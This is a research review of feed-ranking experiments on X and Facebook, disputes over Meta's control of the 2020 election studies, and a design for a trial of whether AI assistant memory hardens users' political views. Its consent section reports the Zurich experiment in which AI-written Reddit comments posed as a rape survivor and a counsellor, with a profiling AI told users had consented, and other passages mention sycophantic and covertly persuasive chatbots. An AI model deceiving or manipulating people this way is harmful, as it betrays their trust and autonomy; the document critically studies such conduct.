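Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied hostile political posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it in 2025. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted and reordered their feeds within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

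After three days with no changes, the extension altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added an average of about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder. Both results were barely statistically significant, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

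Adding 23% more hostile posts shifted feelings about as much as removing 91% of them. The similar effect sizes seem to conflict with the asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found, but the increase in exposure was much smaller than the reduction. This fits the warning that increasing exposure may matter more than reducing it, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. The added posts also came from the participant's own side, whereas the extension removed hostile posts from both sides. Of the feed experiments described here, the one that added posts most closely resembles the worry about memory, because it gave people more political content that suited their existing views.

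### Why the choice of outcome matters

The experiments on X affected different outcomes. Seven weeks of the algorithm changed users' policy opinions but not their affective polarization, while one week of reordering hostile posts changed users' feelings about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings are slower to change than opinions about current events. If they had measured only affective polarization, they would have found no political effect of the algorithm.

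The measured effect also depends on when researchers ask. Piccardi and colleagues inserted short surveys into the feed, where seeing fewer hostile posts changed feelings towards the other party by 3.24 points, compared with 2.11 in the survey afterwards. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that it is unknown whether this change lasts. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference was no longer significant by the final survey.

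*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about the other side than tweets in chronological order did. This result measures reactions to particular tweets, which may not change how someone feels about the other party weeks later. The seven-week study compared the same two types of feed and found an effect close to zero on the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization.

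Headlines can also make the studies seem further apart than they are. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two-point effect with about three years of growth in affective polarization in the United States. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, the 0.031 SD fall among people who left Facebook, which the researchers treat as indistinguishable from zero, equals about a year and a half of growth. One survey measured only warmth towards the opposing party, while the other compared attitudes towards both parties, but the two effects may still differ by only a point or two.

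### How an assistant differs from a feed

People see far more political content in a feed than in conversations with an assistant. At 267 posts a day, 13.5% of them political, a participant in the Facebook trials would see more than 400 political posts in 12 days. Based on the usage figures for assistants, a user would have about one political conversation in that time. Memory also has only a small effect on each answer. Nyhan and colleagues changed the share of like-minded posts by 0.77 SD, while the Princeton audit found that memory moved ChatGPT's answers 0.10 SD towards the user's party. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is scaled by variation between users and the second by variation between answers. But the large change to feeds had little effect, so a small change to occasional answers is unlikely to affect the average user's political beliefs much.

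However, an answer from an assistant may influence people more than a post does. People scroll past most posts, but they ask an assistant a question because they want the answer, and they can follow it up. Readers can also judge the politics of a conservative activist's post from the name on it, whereas an assistant has no declared side. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. The results from feeds can't show how much these differences matter.

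X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts for both Democrats and Republicans, so the researchers could detect its effect in average opinions. An assistant's memory, by contrast, would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so its effects could cancel out in that average.

Assistants are also unlikely to write angry partisan posts like those Piccardi and colleagues moved around in feeds. If hostility is what changes feelings about the other party, a polite assistant might make users more certain of their opinions without making them dislike their opponents more. Affective polarization, the outcome feed researchers have studied most, could then be one of the less sensitive measures of memory's effects.

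Users can partly undo a treatment in experiments on both social media feeds and AI assistants. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of like-minded posts in people's feeds, those people became more likely to click on or respond to the ones they still saw. Similarly, someone whose assistant has no memory can restate her opinions in each conversation.

On X, the accounts that people followed because of the algorithm stayed in their feeds after it was switched off. An assistant with memory turned off should stop using its stored notes immediately, so any lasting effect would have to come from the user, who may have changed her mind or learned to phrase her questions in a way that invites agreement. Switching memory off for people who have had it for a year is therefore a different test from switching it on for people who have never used it, and the results from X suggest that researchers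 shouldn't expect equal and opposite effects.

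## Who controlled the feed experiments, and what critics disputed

The Facebook trials provide much of the evidence that changing what people see has little effect on their politics within a few months. But Meta funded these trials of its own products, held the data, and changed its ranking system partway through. How much to trust the null results depends partly on what the outside academics could decide and check for themselves.

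### How Meta and the academics divided control

The academics had reason to be wary. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes an earlier data-sharing project, Social Science One, whose biggest backers quit because Meta took so long to supply data. Some of the data Meta did supply turned out to be faulty.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the 2020 study's independent observer and gives the fullest account of it. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews with people on both sides, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. He published his assessment in *Science*, and Hendrix interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The table combines his account with those from Nyhan and colleagues and from the Columbia Journalism Review's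 *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023).

| Task | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Funding | Meta provided $20 million, but the academics took no pay from it |
| Choosing the academics | The two lead academics, from people already connected with Social Science One |
| Designing the experiments | The academics, together with Meta's researchers and within limits that Meta set |
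| Surveys | NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta |
| Analysis | The lead academics decided what to analyse and worked on the code with Meta's researchers, who handled the raw data |
| Text and conclusions | The lead academics |
| Blocking a paper | Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, but not because of the findings |

Meta's executives were supposed to learn the results of the first four papers only a few weeks before publication, but the company's researchers, who were co-authors, knew them much earlier.

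### "Independence by permission"

Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking" and considered the results trustworthy. He also concluded that the project should not be a model for later ones, because it had "independence by permission". The academics could write what they liked, but only about experiments that Meta had agreed to run.

Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarization. Meta refused, so the trials tested only changes such as reordering the feed or paying people to leave the platform. A similar limit would affect a study of assistants. Researchers could turn memory off with an existing setting, but if they also wanted a version that remembers everything except politics, a developer would have to build it.

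Researchers who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them see data on individual users. The academics on this project declined because they wanted no financial tie to Meta, so they never had the raw data on their own computers. They could read and check the code, and watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran it.

That arrangement can catch a mistake in the analysis but is much less likely to catch one in the underlying data. If Meta's systems had left some users out, correct code would still have produced a wrong answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which researchers had already written several papers with the Social Science One data when they learned that it was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Taking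 temporary jobs at Meta would have given the academics a better chance of spotting such a gap, but critics could then have said that Meta's employees had cleared the company.

Outsiders also have trouble knowing what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. One team had asked for network data, meaning who is connected to whom, and Meta had said no. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, because another team in the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He did find that Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions about methods.

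Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers before the others. There were innocent reasons for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. The order couldn't change any paper's results, but it made the first headlines about null findings.

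Some of the weaknesses came from haste. The team started in the spring of 2020 and had to design, register and get ethical approval for everything before the autumn. Wagner would have preferred to begin in January of the year before the election and to start some people's treatment earlier than others', to see whether the campaign itself made attitudes harder to change. He also told Times Higher Education (*Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023) that future projects need longer lead times and more protection for company employees who reveal how their platforms work.

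### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

The main scientific dispute is about what the control group saw. Around the 2020 election, Meta made temporary changes to Facebook that it called "break glass" measures, some of which reduced the visibility of news from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 changes to the news feed during the trial that compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a chronological feed. The usual algorithm was the control condition, so the control changed partway through the trial. Andrew Guess and colleagues did not report this in their paper on the trial.

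Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count how often Facebook users saw links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of these views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. They found similar results with a different set of source ratings.

Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that gap may have come from the emergency changes. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the changes caused the whole 24% drop, began on 3 November and had no effect on the chronological feed. They would then have covered 51 of the trial's 91 days and lowered the algorithmic feed's average by about 13%. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy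 content than the chronological one. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm still reduced misinformation, but by less than the paper implied.

This is only an approximation, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also compared different periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other events around the election may have contributed to the drop. They note that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate, and that the public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

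The effect of the changes on the findings about political attitudes is less clear. If they made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, the trial compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm, and the ordinary one might have been more polarizing. This problem affects the other feed trials less. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, both groups had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency changes should have reached both and the comparison is still fair. But they measured attitudes only after the election, when the feed may have been at its least typical, so their null result may apply less well to Facebook in an ordinary month.

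Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures their pollution. They also call the measures secret, which is only partly right. Facebook said in a memo about the election that it had spoken publicly about them before and after Election Day, and Platformer mentioned them in its coverage of the first papers. But the details were not public, and the published papers did not mention that the measures had overlapped with the trials. Meta said it took the measures because of the risk of harm around a contested election. Bagchi and colleagues don't allege that Meta was trying to influence the study, but they point out that a company could do so if it knew researchers were watching.

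Guess and colleagues have partly conceded the point. They wrote in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, report that they later acknowledged that the emergency changes could have affected their findings. Co-author Neil Malhotra stresses in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the research applies only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. *Science* printed the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial by two of its editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors accepted that the emergency changes may have affected the paper's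 conclusions.

The original caveat that another algorithm might give a different result was true, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that the algorithm had changed during the trial. With the dates of the changes, the authors could have analysed exposure before and after them separately.

A trial of assistant memory could have the same problem. If the developer releases a new model to everyone during the trial, both groups get it and the comparison remains valid. But if the developer rebuilds the memory system, as OpenAI did in June 2026, the change affects only the group with memory. The trial's average result would then combine the effects of two different memory systems.

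### Whose labels the researchers used

Another dispute is about how the researchers sorted content into political categories. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics from the project, object to a published claim that studies like theirs gave industry partners "control over the coding of variables", though they agree that companies have too much power over data. The *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answers that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers make their findings hard for others to replicate.

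The trial that reduced like-minded content used Facebook's software to estimate users' political leanings. The academics chose the cut-offs between left and right and compared the software's estimates with what people said about their ideology, their party and Donald Trump. So Meta didn't dictate the categories, but nobody outside the company could rebuild them from scratch. Other academics can apply to a University of Michigan archive for de-identified data, but they can check the analysis more easily than the political labels.

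Errors in the labels would probably have weakened the treatment. If the software mistook a conservative for a liberal, the altered feed would have hidden posts from the wrong side, pulling the average effect towards zero.

### How Meta and *Science* summarized the findings

When the first four papers came out in July 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as largely good news for the company. Clegg (2023) wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". According to Platformer, Talia Jomini Stroud, one of the two lead academics, told the Wall Street Journal that this was "not the statement we would make". Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers and the wider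 research. He also noted that nobody serious had argued social media was the only cause of polarization, so the word "alone" made the claim easy to defend.

Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and her co-leader, Joshua Tucker, objected. The academics had hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's.

*Science* put "Wired to Split" on its cover, and Meta and some of the outside researchers asked it to add a question mark. The journal declined, and Meagan Phelan, who worked on that issue of the journal, told Meta that the findings suggested its algorithms were "an important part of what is keeping people divided". The evidence for that claim came mainly from a paper showing that liberals and conservatives saw quite different political news on Facebook. Solomon Messing, a co-author of earlier Facebook research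 on the subject, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the paper greatly overstates the influence of feed ranking because it analyses whole websites.

Both summaries were too strong. A difference in the news people see doesn't show that the news divided them, and null results from three months of altered feeds can't rule out effects from years on Facebook. David Garcia of the University of Konstanz also objected, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, that the trials changed individuals' feeds, while polarization is a collective phenomenon. A participant with a calmer feed still has friends, politicians and newspapers that respond to everyone else's unchanged feeds.

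### The wider argument about industry influence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the Meta study as one case of a broader problem. They argue that companies can bias research without anyone faking a result, by keeping unfavourable internal findings private, funding academics whose interests suit them, or steering studies towards designs unlikely to find harm. They use the term "performative collaboration" for partnerships that serve a company's goals, such as good publicity, more than science.

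One of their examples is a partnership between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. Four laboratories will receive data about teenage users but may not ask for the content those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without that content, the laboratories can't test whether such material does harm.

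Their criticism of the 2020 study's statistics is weaker. When people left Facebook, the fall in support for Trump had a p-value of 0.015, which rose to 0.076 after correction for testing several outcomes, so the researchers did not count it as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the significance threshold in a 2010 paper from Facebook on the benefits of using the site was 0.1. The standards are inconsistent, but correcting for several outcomes is good practice, and it is the older paper's lenient threshold that needs justification.

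They also doubt that preregistration offers enough protection, since researchers often depart from their plans, and the trial of like-minded content disclosed about three dozen departures. Disclosed departures are less worrying than undisclosed ones because readers can judge them. Preregistration also doesn't constrain decisions a company makes before the plan exists, including whether to look at its own data first and then offer academics only the studies whose results it expects to like.

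Evidence from other industries lends some support to these concerns. Heiss and Freiling cite a review of research on whether sugary drinks are linked to obesity and diabetes. Most industry-sponsored studies found no link, while nearly all independent studies found one. Heiss and Freiling call for similar comparisons of social media research, which would need many more studies than now exist.

The feed experiments allow a crude version of that comparison. The trial on X, which had no help from the company, found political effects where the Meta trials found almost none, which resembles the pattern in the research on sugary drinks. But the effects on X appeared only when people switched the algorithm on. Switching it off, which is closer to what the Meta trials tested, had no significant effect on X either, so Meta's involvement is less likely to have produced the null results.

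### What the partnership made possible

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want some collaboration with companies to continue, because companies have data that academics can't get elsewhere. Wagner believes the 2020 papers would have been impossible without Meta. The trial of like-minded content had nearly five times as many participants as the trial on X, enough for a good chance of detecting a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD.

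Meta also assigned the treatments on its own servers, so participants had nothing to install and no setting to remember. A browser extension, by contrast, changes the feed only in the browser where a participant installs it, so anyone who opens the phone app sees the ordinary feed.

Meta's logs were also more reliable than people's memories of what they had scrolled past. Without the logs, researchers would probably never have known that a technical problem briefly raised the amount of like-minded content in the altered feeds on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day.

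Some critics want laws that require companies to open their data, so that access doesn't depend on an invitation. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* draws that lesson from the project. Such laws would let academics examine records that a company might prefer to keep private, but wouldn't let them change a product for thousands of people. An experiment run on a company's servers would still need its cooperation, so the terms of that cooperation matter.

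The table pairs each dispute with a safeguard that would have settled or at least narrowed it. Bagchi and colleagues called for companies to disclose major algorithm changes, and Wagner called for protecting employees who share information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues called for secure data facilities with independent gatekeepers, and Heiss and Freiling called for independent bodies to distribute companies' money.

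| Dispute | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Meta changed its ranking during the trials, and the papers did not report it | A dated log of every relevant change, published with separate results for the periods before and after |
| The academics could not inspect the raw data | A secure facility outside the company where academics run their own code on the raw data |
| Facebook's software decided which sources were like-minded | Academics label a random sample themselves and publish how often the software agrees |
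| A team learned too late that some network data was available | A written inventory of the data before anyone designs a study, and protection for employees who volunteer information |
| Meta could refuse experiments | Refusals only on stated grounds such as privacy, law or safety, with each one made public |
| The academics came from a circle that Meta already knew | An open competition judged by an independent panel |
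| Meta paid for the research | An independent body that collects the company's money and decides how to spend it |
| The papers expected to show small effects came out first | An order of publication fixed before anyone sees results |
| Meta and *Science* drew opposite lessons from the papers | A plain-language summary by the lead academics, released before the company or the journal comments |

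## Designing a randomized trial of assistant memory

The simplest trial compares users whose assistant has memory with users whose assistant doesn't. If beliefs harden more in the first group, memory is the cause. But the researchers won't know whether memory had this effect by leading the assistant to cater to users' politics or by making it more useful and trusted.

### Four versions of the assistant

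Two more versions can separate these explanations and test a possible fix:

- Full memory: the assistant works as the developer ships it.
- No memory: the assistant starts every conversation afresh.
- Memory without politics: the assistant remembers the user's job, hobbies and projects, but software removes political content before it reaches the model.
- Even-handed memory: the assistant has full memory and a standing instruction not to favour the user's side. The proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* includes a similar instruction, which tells the chatbot to present several perspectives, separate facts from values and flag uncertainty.

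Suppose the average reinforcement score is +0.5 with full memory, −1.2 with memory that excludes politics, and −1.5 with no memory. The total effect of memory is then 2.0 points, of which political content accounts for 1.7. The other 0.3 comes from everything else memory does, such as building rapport or encouraging people to use the assistant more.

Existing evidence suggests that rapport will play a small part. Memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) gave 40 people an AI diary companion for four months and randomly switched it among seven types of memory from session to session. Average satisfaction with each type was within 0.06 SD of satisfaction with the simplest. However, even the simplest kept a summary of earlier conversations, so the study didn't compare memory with no memory.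 Switching between sessions wouldn't work for a study of beliefs, because a view that hardens under one type of memory may stay hardened under the next. Each person should keep one version throughout.

Asking users not to save political information isn't enough to keep politics out of memory, because ChatGPT creates nearly all memories without a request. Dash and colleagues found this, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same in 7,051 memory updates. If the assistant keeps a prose profile, it is safest to write the profile only from the user's non-political conversations. Researchers could then ask another model to guess each person's party from the profile. If it guesses better than it can from age and state alone, the profile still contains political clues, which would make the political part of memory look less important than it is.

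The versions must be identical in every other way. Every version should have the same instructions on how to personalize, unlike in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, and these should be worded to apply "if you know anything about the user". The version without politics also works as a placebo because it adds personal text that isn't political, like the houseplant memory Hagar used.

The even-handed version can show whether an instruction reduces entrenchment, but not whether it does so by counteracting memory. If the instruction lowers the score by 1.5 points with memory and by 0.5 points without it, only 1.0 point of the reduction comes from counteracting memory. Measuring this requires another group that has the instruction but no memory.

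A group without the study's assistant is more important, because memory might only cancel the assistant's moderating effect, as added sycophancy did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. This group represents life as usual rather than life without AI, because many people in it will still use ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Gaining memory and losing it

Researchers should study people who are new to assistant memory separately from long-time users. New users can show whether gaining memory hardens their political views, while long-time users can show only whether losing it softens them. On X, switching the feed algorithm on changed users' attitudes, but switching it off did not change them back.

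Turning memory on for people who haven't used it tests something closer to the original worry, but such people are hard to find and may be unusual. Someone who has kept memory off for two years probably cares more about privacy than most users. Their assistant will also start with nothing stored, so the trial will measure the effects of months of memory rather than years.

Long-time users already have a rich profile with their usual assistants. Researchers could import some of it through summaries written by those assistants, like the ones Velez and colleagues attached to their chatbot's system prompt. In a trial of memory, the summary should go into the memory store instead, because putting it in the system prompt would give the assistant information about the user even in the group without memory.

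Researchers also need to check what information the model still has about a user when memory is off. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT neither creates nor uses memories in that setting. But custom instructions are a separate feature, and, as in the Princeton audit, the model may still have the user's name, approximate location and usage data. The name and location may be enough for a rough guess at the user's politics.

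Having memory turned on can also mean different things for different participants. In June 2025, OpenAI extended its improved memory to free users, but gave them a lightweight version with short-term continuity, while paying users got a longer-term version. A trial that uses people's own accounts should put everyone on the same plan.

### Where to run the trial

Researchers can build their own assistant, work through participants' existing accounts, or ask a developer to assign memory.

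| Setting | Realism | Control | Scale | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-built assistant | Medium: people must adopt a new product, and its memory only imitates commercial ones | High: researchers can build every version and log what the model receives | Thousands of people | High, although researchers usually rent the model from a developer |
| Own accounts with a browser extension | High: people keep their usual assistant and its memories | Low: memory is either on or off, and the extension doesn't cover phone apps | Hundreds to thousands | High, but the company can change the product or block the extension |
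| Assignment by the developer | High: people use the usual product on every device | High, if the developer agrees to build each version | Tens of thousands or more | Low without strong safeguards |

Velez and colleagues show that building a custom assistant is feasible, though recruiting participants is laborious. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and about one in 1,100 (4,423) enrolled. Over the first four weeks, participants' average rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42.

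A model may not use the memory it is given. In one version of Sumida and colleagues' diary companion, the model received every earlier message, but when users referred to something from a past session, its replies showed recall of it only 22% of the time. A team that builds its own assistant should therefore check whether the assistant's answers use its memory before recruiting participants.

Researchers have much less influence over what the assistant remembers in people's own accounts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an attempt to give two ChatGPT accounts political memories. ChatGPT saved support for diversity programmes at the first attempt, but 11 messages supporting gun rights left nothing in memory, and the experimenters had to try again later. OpenAI says users can now edit a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and tell it which topics to bring up. These controls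 could be a crude way to remove politics, but nobody outside the company could confirm that they had worked.

A developer could enforce the assignment. OpenAI already lets parents turn off memory in a teenager's linked account, so it is technically possible for someone other than the user to control the setting.

The custom-built assistant is the best place to start, because researchers can create all four versions without anyone's permission. If full memory has an effect there, a developer could then run a trial comparing only memory on with memory off to test whether the effect holds in a real product.

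### How long the trial should last

At one political conversation every 12 days, the average participant would have about 14 chances to receive a slanted answer in a 24-week trial, compared with about five in an eight-week trial. If the effects accumulate, the longer trial is much more likely to detect them.

To show whether an effect grows, levels off or fades, the trial needs two surveys before memory is turned on and at least three after. Velez and colleagues asked about universal basic income every week, which gives a detailed timeline but may prompt people to think about the subject more than they otherwise would. Surveying every eight weeks is a reasonable compromise, with political questions mixed in among others about work, health and technology.

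The trial should include a follow-up after treatment ends. Everyone who has the study's assistant would use it without memory for two months and then answer the questions again. If the groups still differ, memory's effect on beliefs lasts after memory is turned off. If the difference disappears, the effect needed regular reinforcement.

Researchers should commit to the follow-up before seeing any results, so that a small early effect doesn't lead them to cancel it, as Velez and colleagues did.

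### What could go wrong

Half of the problems below would make the effect of memory look smaller than it is, and the rest could make it look smaller or larger.

| Threat | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People turn memory back on | Towards zero | Lock the setting, or log it every day |
| People without memory switch to another assistant that has it | Towards zero | Make the study's assistant good enough to keep, and ask about other assistants in each survey |
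| People rarely discuss politics | Towards zero | Recruit people who do, run the trial for longer, and offer every group the same political prompts |
| People guess the hypothesis | Upwards if they play along, downwards if they don't want to seem easily influenced | Ask about many subjects, and ask for their guesses at the end |
| The developer releases a new model | Either way, depending on how the new model uses memory | Freeze the model, or log the date and report results before and after it |
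| More people quit one group than another | Either way, depending on who quits | Keep paying people for surveys after they stop using the assistant |

Researchers should analyze all participants in the group they were assigned to, including those who don't stick to their assigned version. Suppose the strongest partisans in the group without memory get frustrated and go back to ChatGPT. Dropping them would make that group look more moderate, and memory would appear to cause entrenchment even if it had no effect. Akbulut and colleagues found that adjusting for participants' use of other AI systems didn't change their results, which is reassuring, but such adjustments can bias the results in the same way if memory affects how much people use other assistants.

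A participant whose assistant has no memory may also restate her opinions in every conversation. This makes the two groups more alike, but researchers don't need to correct for it, because people would do the same outside a trial. They should still count how often it happens, since it could explain a null result.

The biggest risk to the trial is that participants will discuss politics too little with the assistant. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 4.3 million publicly shared conversations and found that most political use was practical, with people looking for information, drafting text, summarizing documents and getting help with institutions far more often than they argued. Memory has little chance to entrench users' views during tasks such as shortening a letter to a senator.

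Velez and colleagues gave every group an economics story and suggested topics, and estimate that without them the covert messages would have taken 11 more weeks to reach the same share of people. But a trial that prompts people to discuss politics measures the effect of memory on people who discuss it that often, not on the average user. Researchers should therefore report the number of political conversations beside the main result.

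Commercial products will almost certainly be updated during a long trial. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list a new default model, a warmer default personality, separate memory for projects and automatic management of saved memories, all introduced between 7 August and 15 October 2025. Some of these changes affect only people with memory on. If researchers can't freeze the product, they can start participants in monthly batches, so that each update reaches the batches at different stages of the trial. They should then repeat the audit after every major update.

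### When researchers can't assign memory

If researchers can't set memory directly, they can randomly choose participants to encourage to change it. For example, they could offer to pay a random half of participants to turn memory on. Some people will ignore the offer and others will already have memory on, so researchers would compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

Suppose 80% of the group that gets the offer has memory on, compared with 50% of the other group, and the first group's average reinforcement score is 0.3 points higher. The offer changed the setting for 30% of people, so the estimated effect on those people is 0.3 / 0.30 = 1.0 point. Velez and colleagues used the same method to estimate the effect of covert arguments on people who received the arguments because they were assigned to.

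This calculation assumes that the offer leads no one to turn memory off and that it affects beliefs only through memory. A payment could violate the second assumption by making people use the assistant more. Paying the comparison group the same amount to change an unrelated setting, such as the assistant's voice, would reduce this problem.

The result also applies only to people whose choice depends on the offer. People who strongly like or distrust the memory feature keep their setting whether or not they get the offer, so the trial can't measure how memory affects them. The method's advantages are that it needs no help from a developer and leaves the final choice to the user.

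Companies sometimes create natural experiments by releasing a feature in one country before another. OpenAI announced an expansion of ChatGPT's memory on 10 April 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI just upgraded memory for ChatGPT* reported that the release excluded the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). On 9 May, OpenAI posted that it had finished releasing the feature to paying users in those countries, according to LatestLY.

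Researchers could analyse a gap like this with difference-in-differences. Suppose American subscribers' average distance from the midpoint rises from 20.0 to 20.6 points over the month, while British subscribers' rises from 18.0 to 18.4. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. This estimate is valid only if the two averages would have changed by the same amount without the new feature.

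Researchers have used this method to study other effects of AI. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy, which temporarily lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, with developers in France or Portugal. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) relied on Change.org releasing its AI writing tool later in Australia, New Zealand and India than in other countries. The outcomes in these studies were code and petitions, which websites had already recorded. Nobody automatically records how confident ChatGPT subscribers are in their views on immigration, so a study of memory would need to start surveying the same people before the release.

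No published study appears to have used ChatGPT's memory releases in this way, and the 2025 gap was poorly suited to it. The gap lasted 29 days, in which an average user would have had two or three political conversations. Saved memories already existed in the excluded countries, so a study would have compared more memory with less. American and European politics also rarely change in the same way over a month, which would have confounded the comparison.

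The release to free users on 3 June 2025 created a regional difference that may have lasted longer. The Decoder (2025) reported that the new feature came on automatically for people outside Europe who already had memory enabled, while people in Europe saw a prompt first. If many Europeans declined, researchers could have compared the regions for months, although free users had only the lightweight version.

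Access was also staggered in June 2026, when US subscribers got the new memory system some weeks before subscribers in other countries. To use the next staggered release, research teams should start surveying a panel of users in several countries before the company announces it.

### Consent, and the Zurich experiment

Participants who know that a study is about memory and politics may behave differently, which could tempt researchers to keep the study secret. A University of Zurich team did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The team posted AI-written comments there for several months before the experiment came to light in April 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that there were more than a thousand comments. Some were written as if by a rape survivor,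 a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The experiment is especially relevant to memory because it also involved profiling. A second AI read users' past posts to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so the bots could tailor their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to that AI, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

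The researchers defended the secrecy, arguing that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also said they had checked every comment for harm and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The forum's moderators said they gladly help researchers who ask first.

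Ethical review did not prevent this. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to better justify its approach, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first. Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. The university at first argued that the findings were too valuable to suppress, but the researchers decided not to publish them.

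Secrecy is much harder to justify in a trial of memory, because participants sign up and the treatment is a feature that many of them could turn on themselves. Researchers can tell participants that the study is about how they use AI and what they think about public issues, that some assistants will remember past conversations, and that the assistants' answers might influence their views. Researchers can withhold the exact hypothesis until the end.

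Researchers shouldn't hide the assistant's memory from participants, because someone who believes an assistant forgets everything may reveal things she would never want it to store. Participants therefore can't be completely blind to their condition, but protecting their privacy justifies this limitation.

Velez and colleagues disclosed only part of their design. Their participants consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, but didn't know that the chatbot had instructions to argue with them. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the trial exempt from full review. This much concealment is easier to defend when the research is about covert persuasion, and a trial of memory doesn't need it.

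Debriefing should tell people which version they had, what the researchers were testing, and what the assistant stored about them. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who left early, and offered to delete their data. They report removing one participant's data on request, so a trial can offer deletion without losing many participants.

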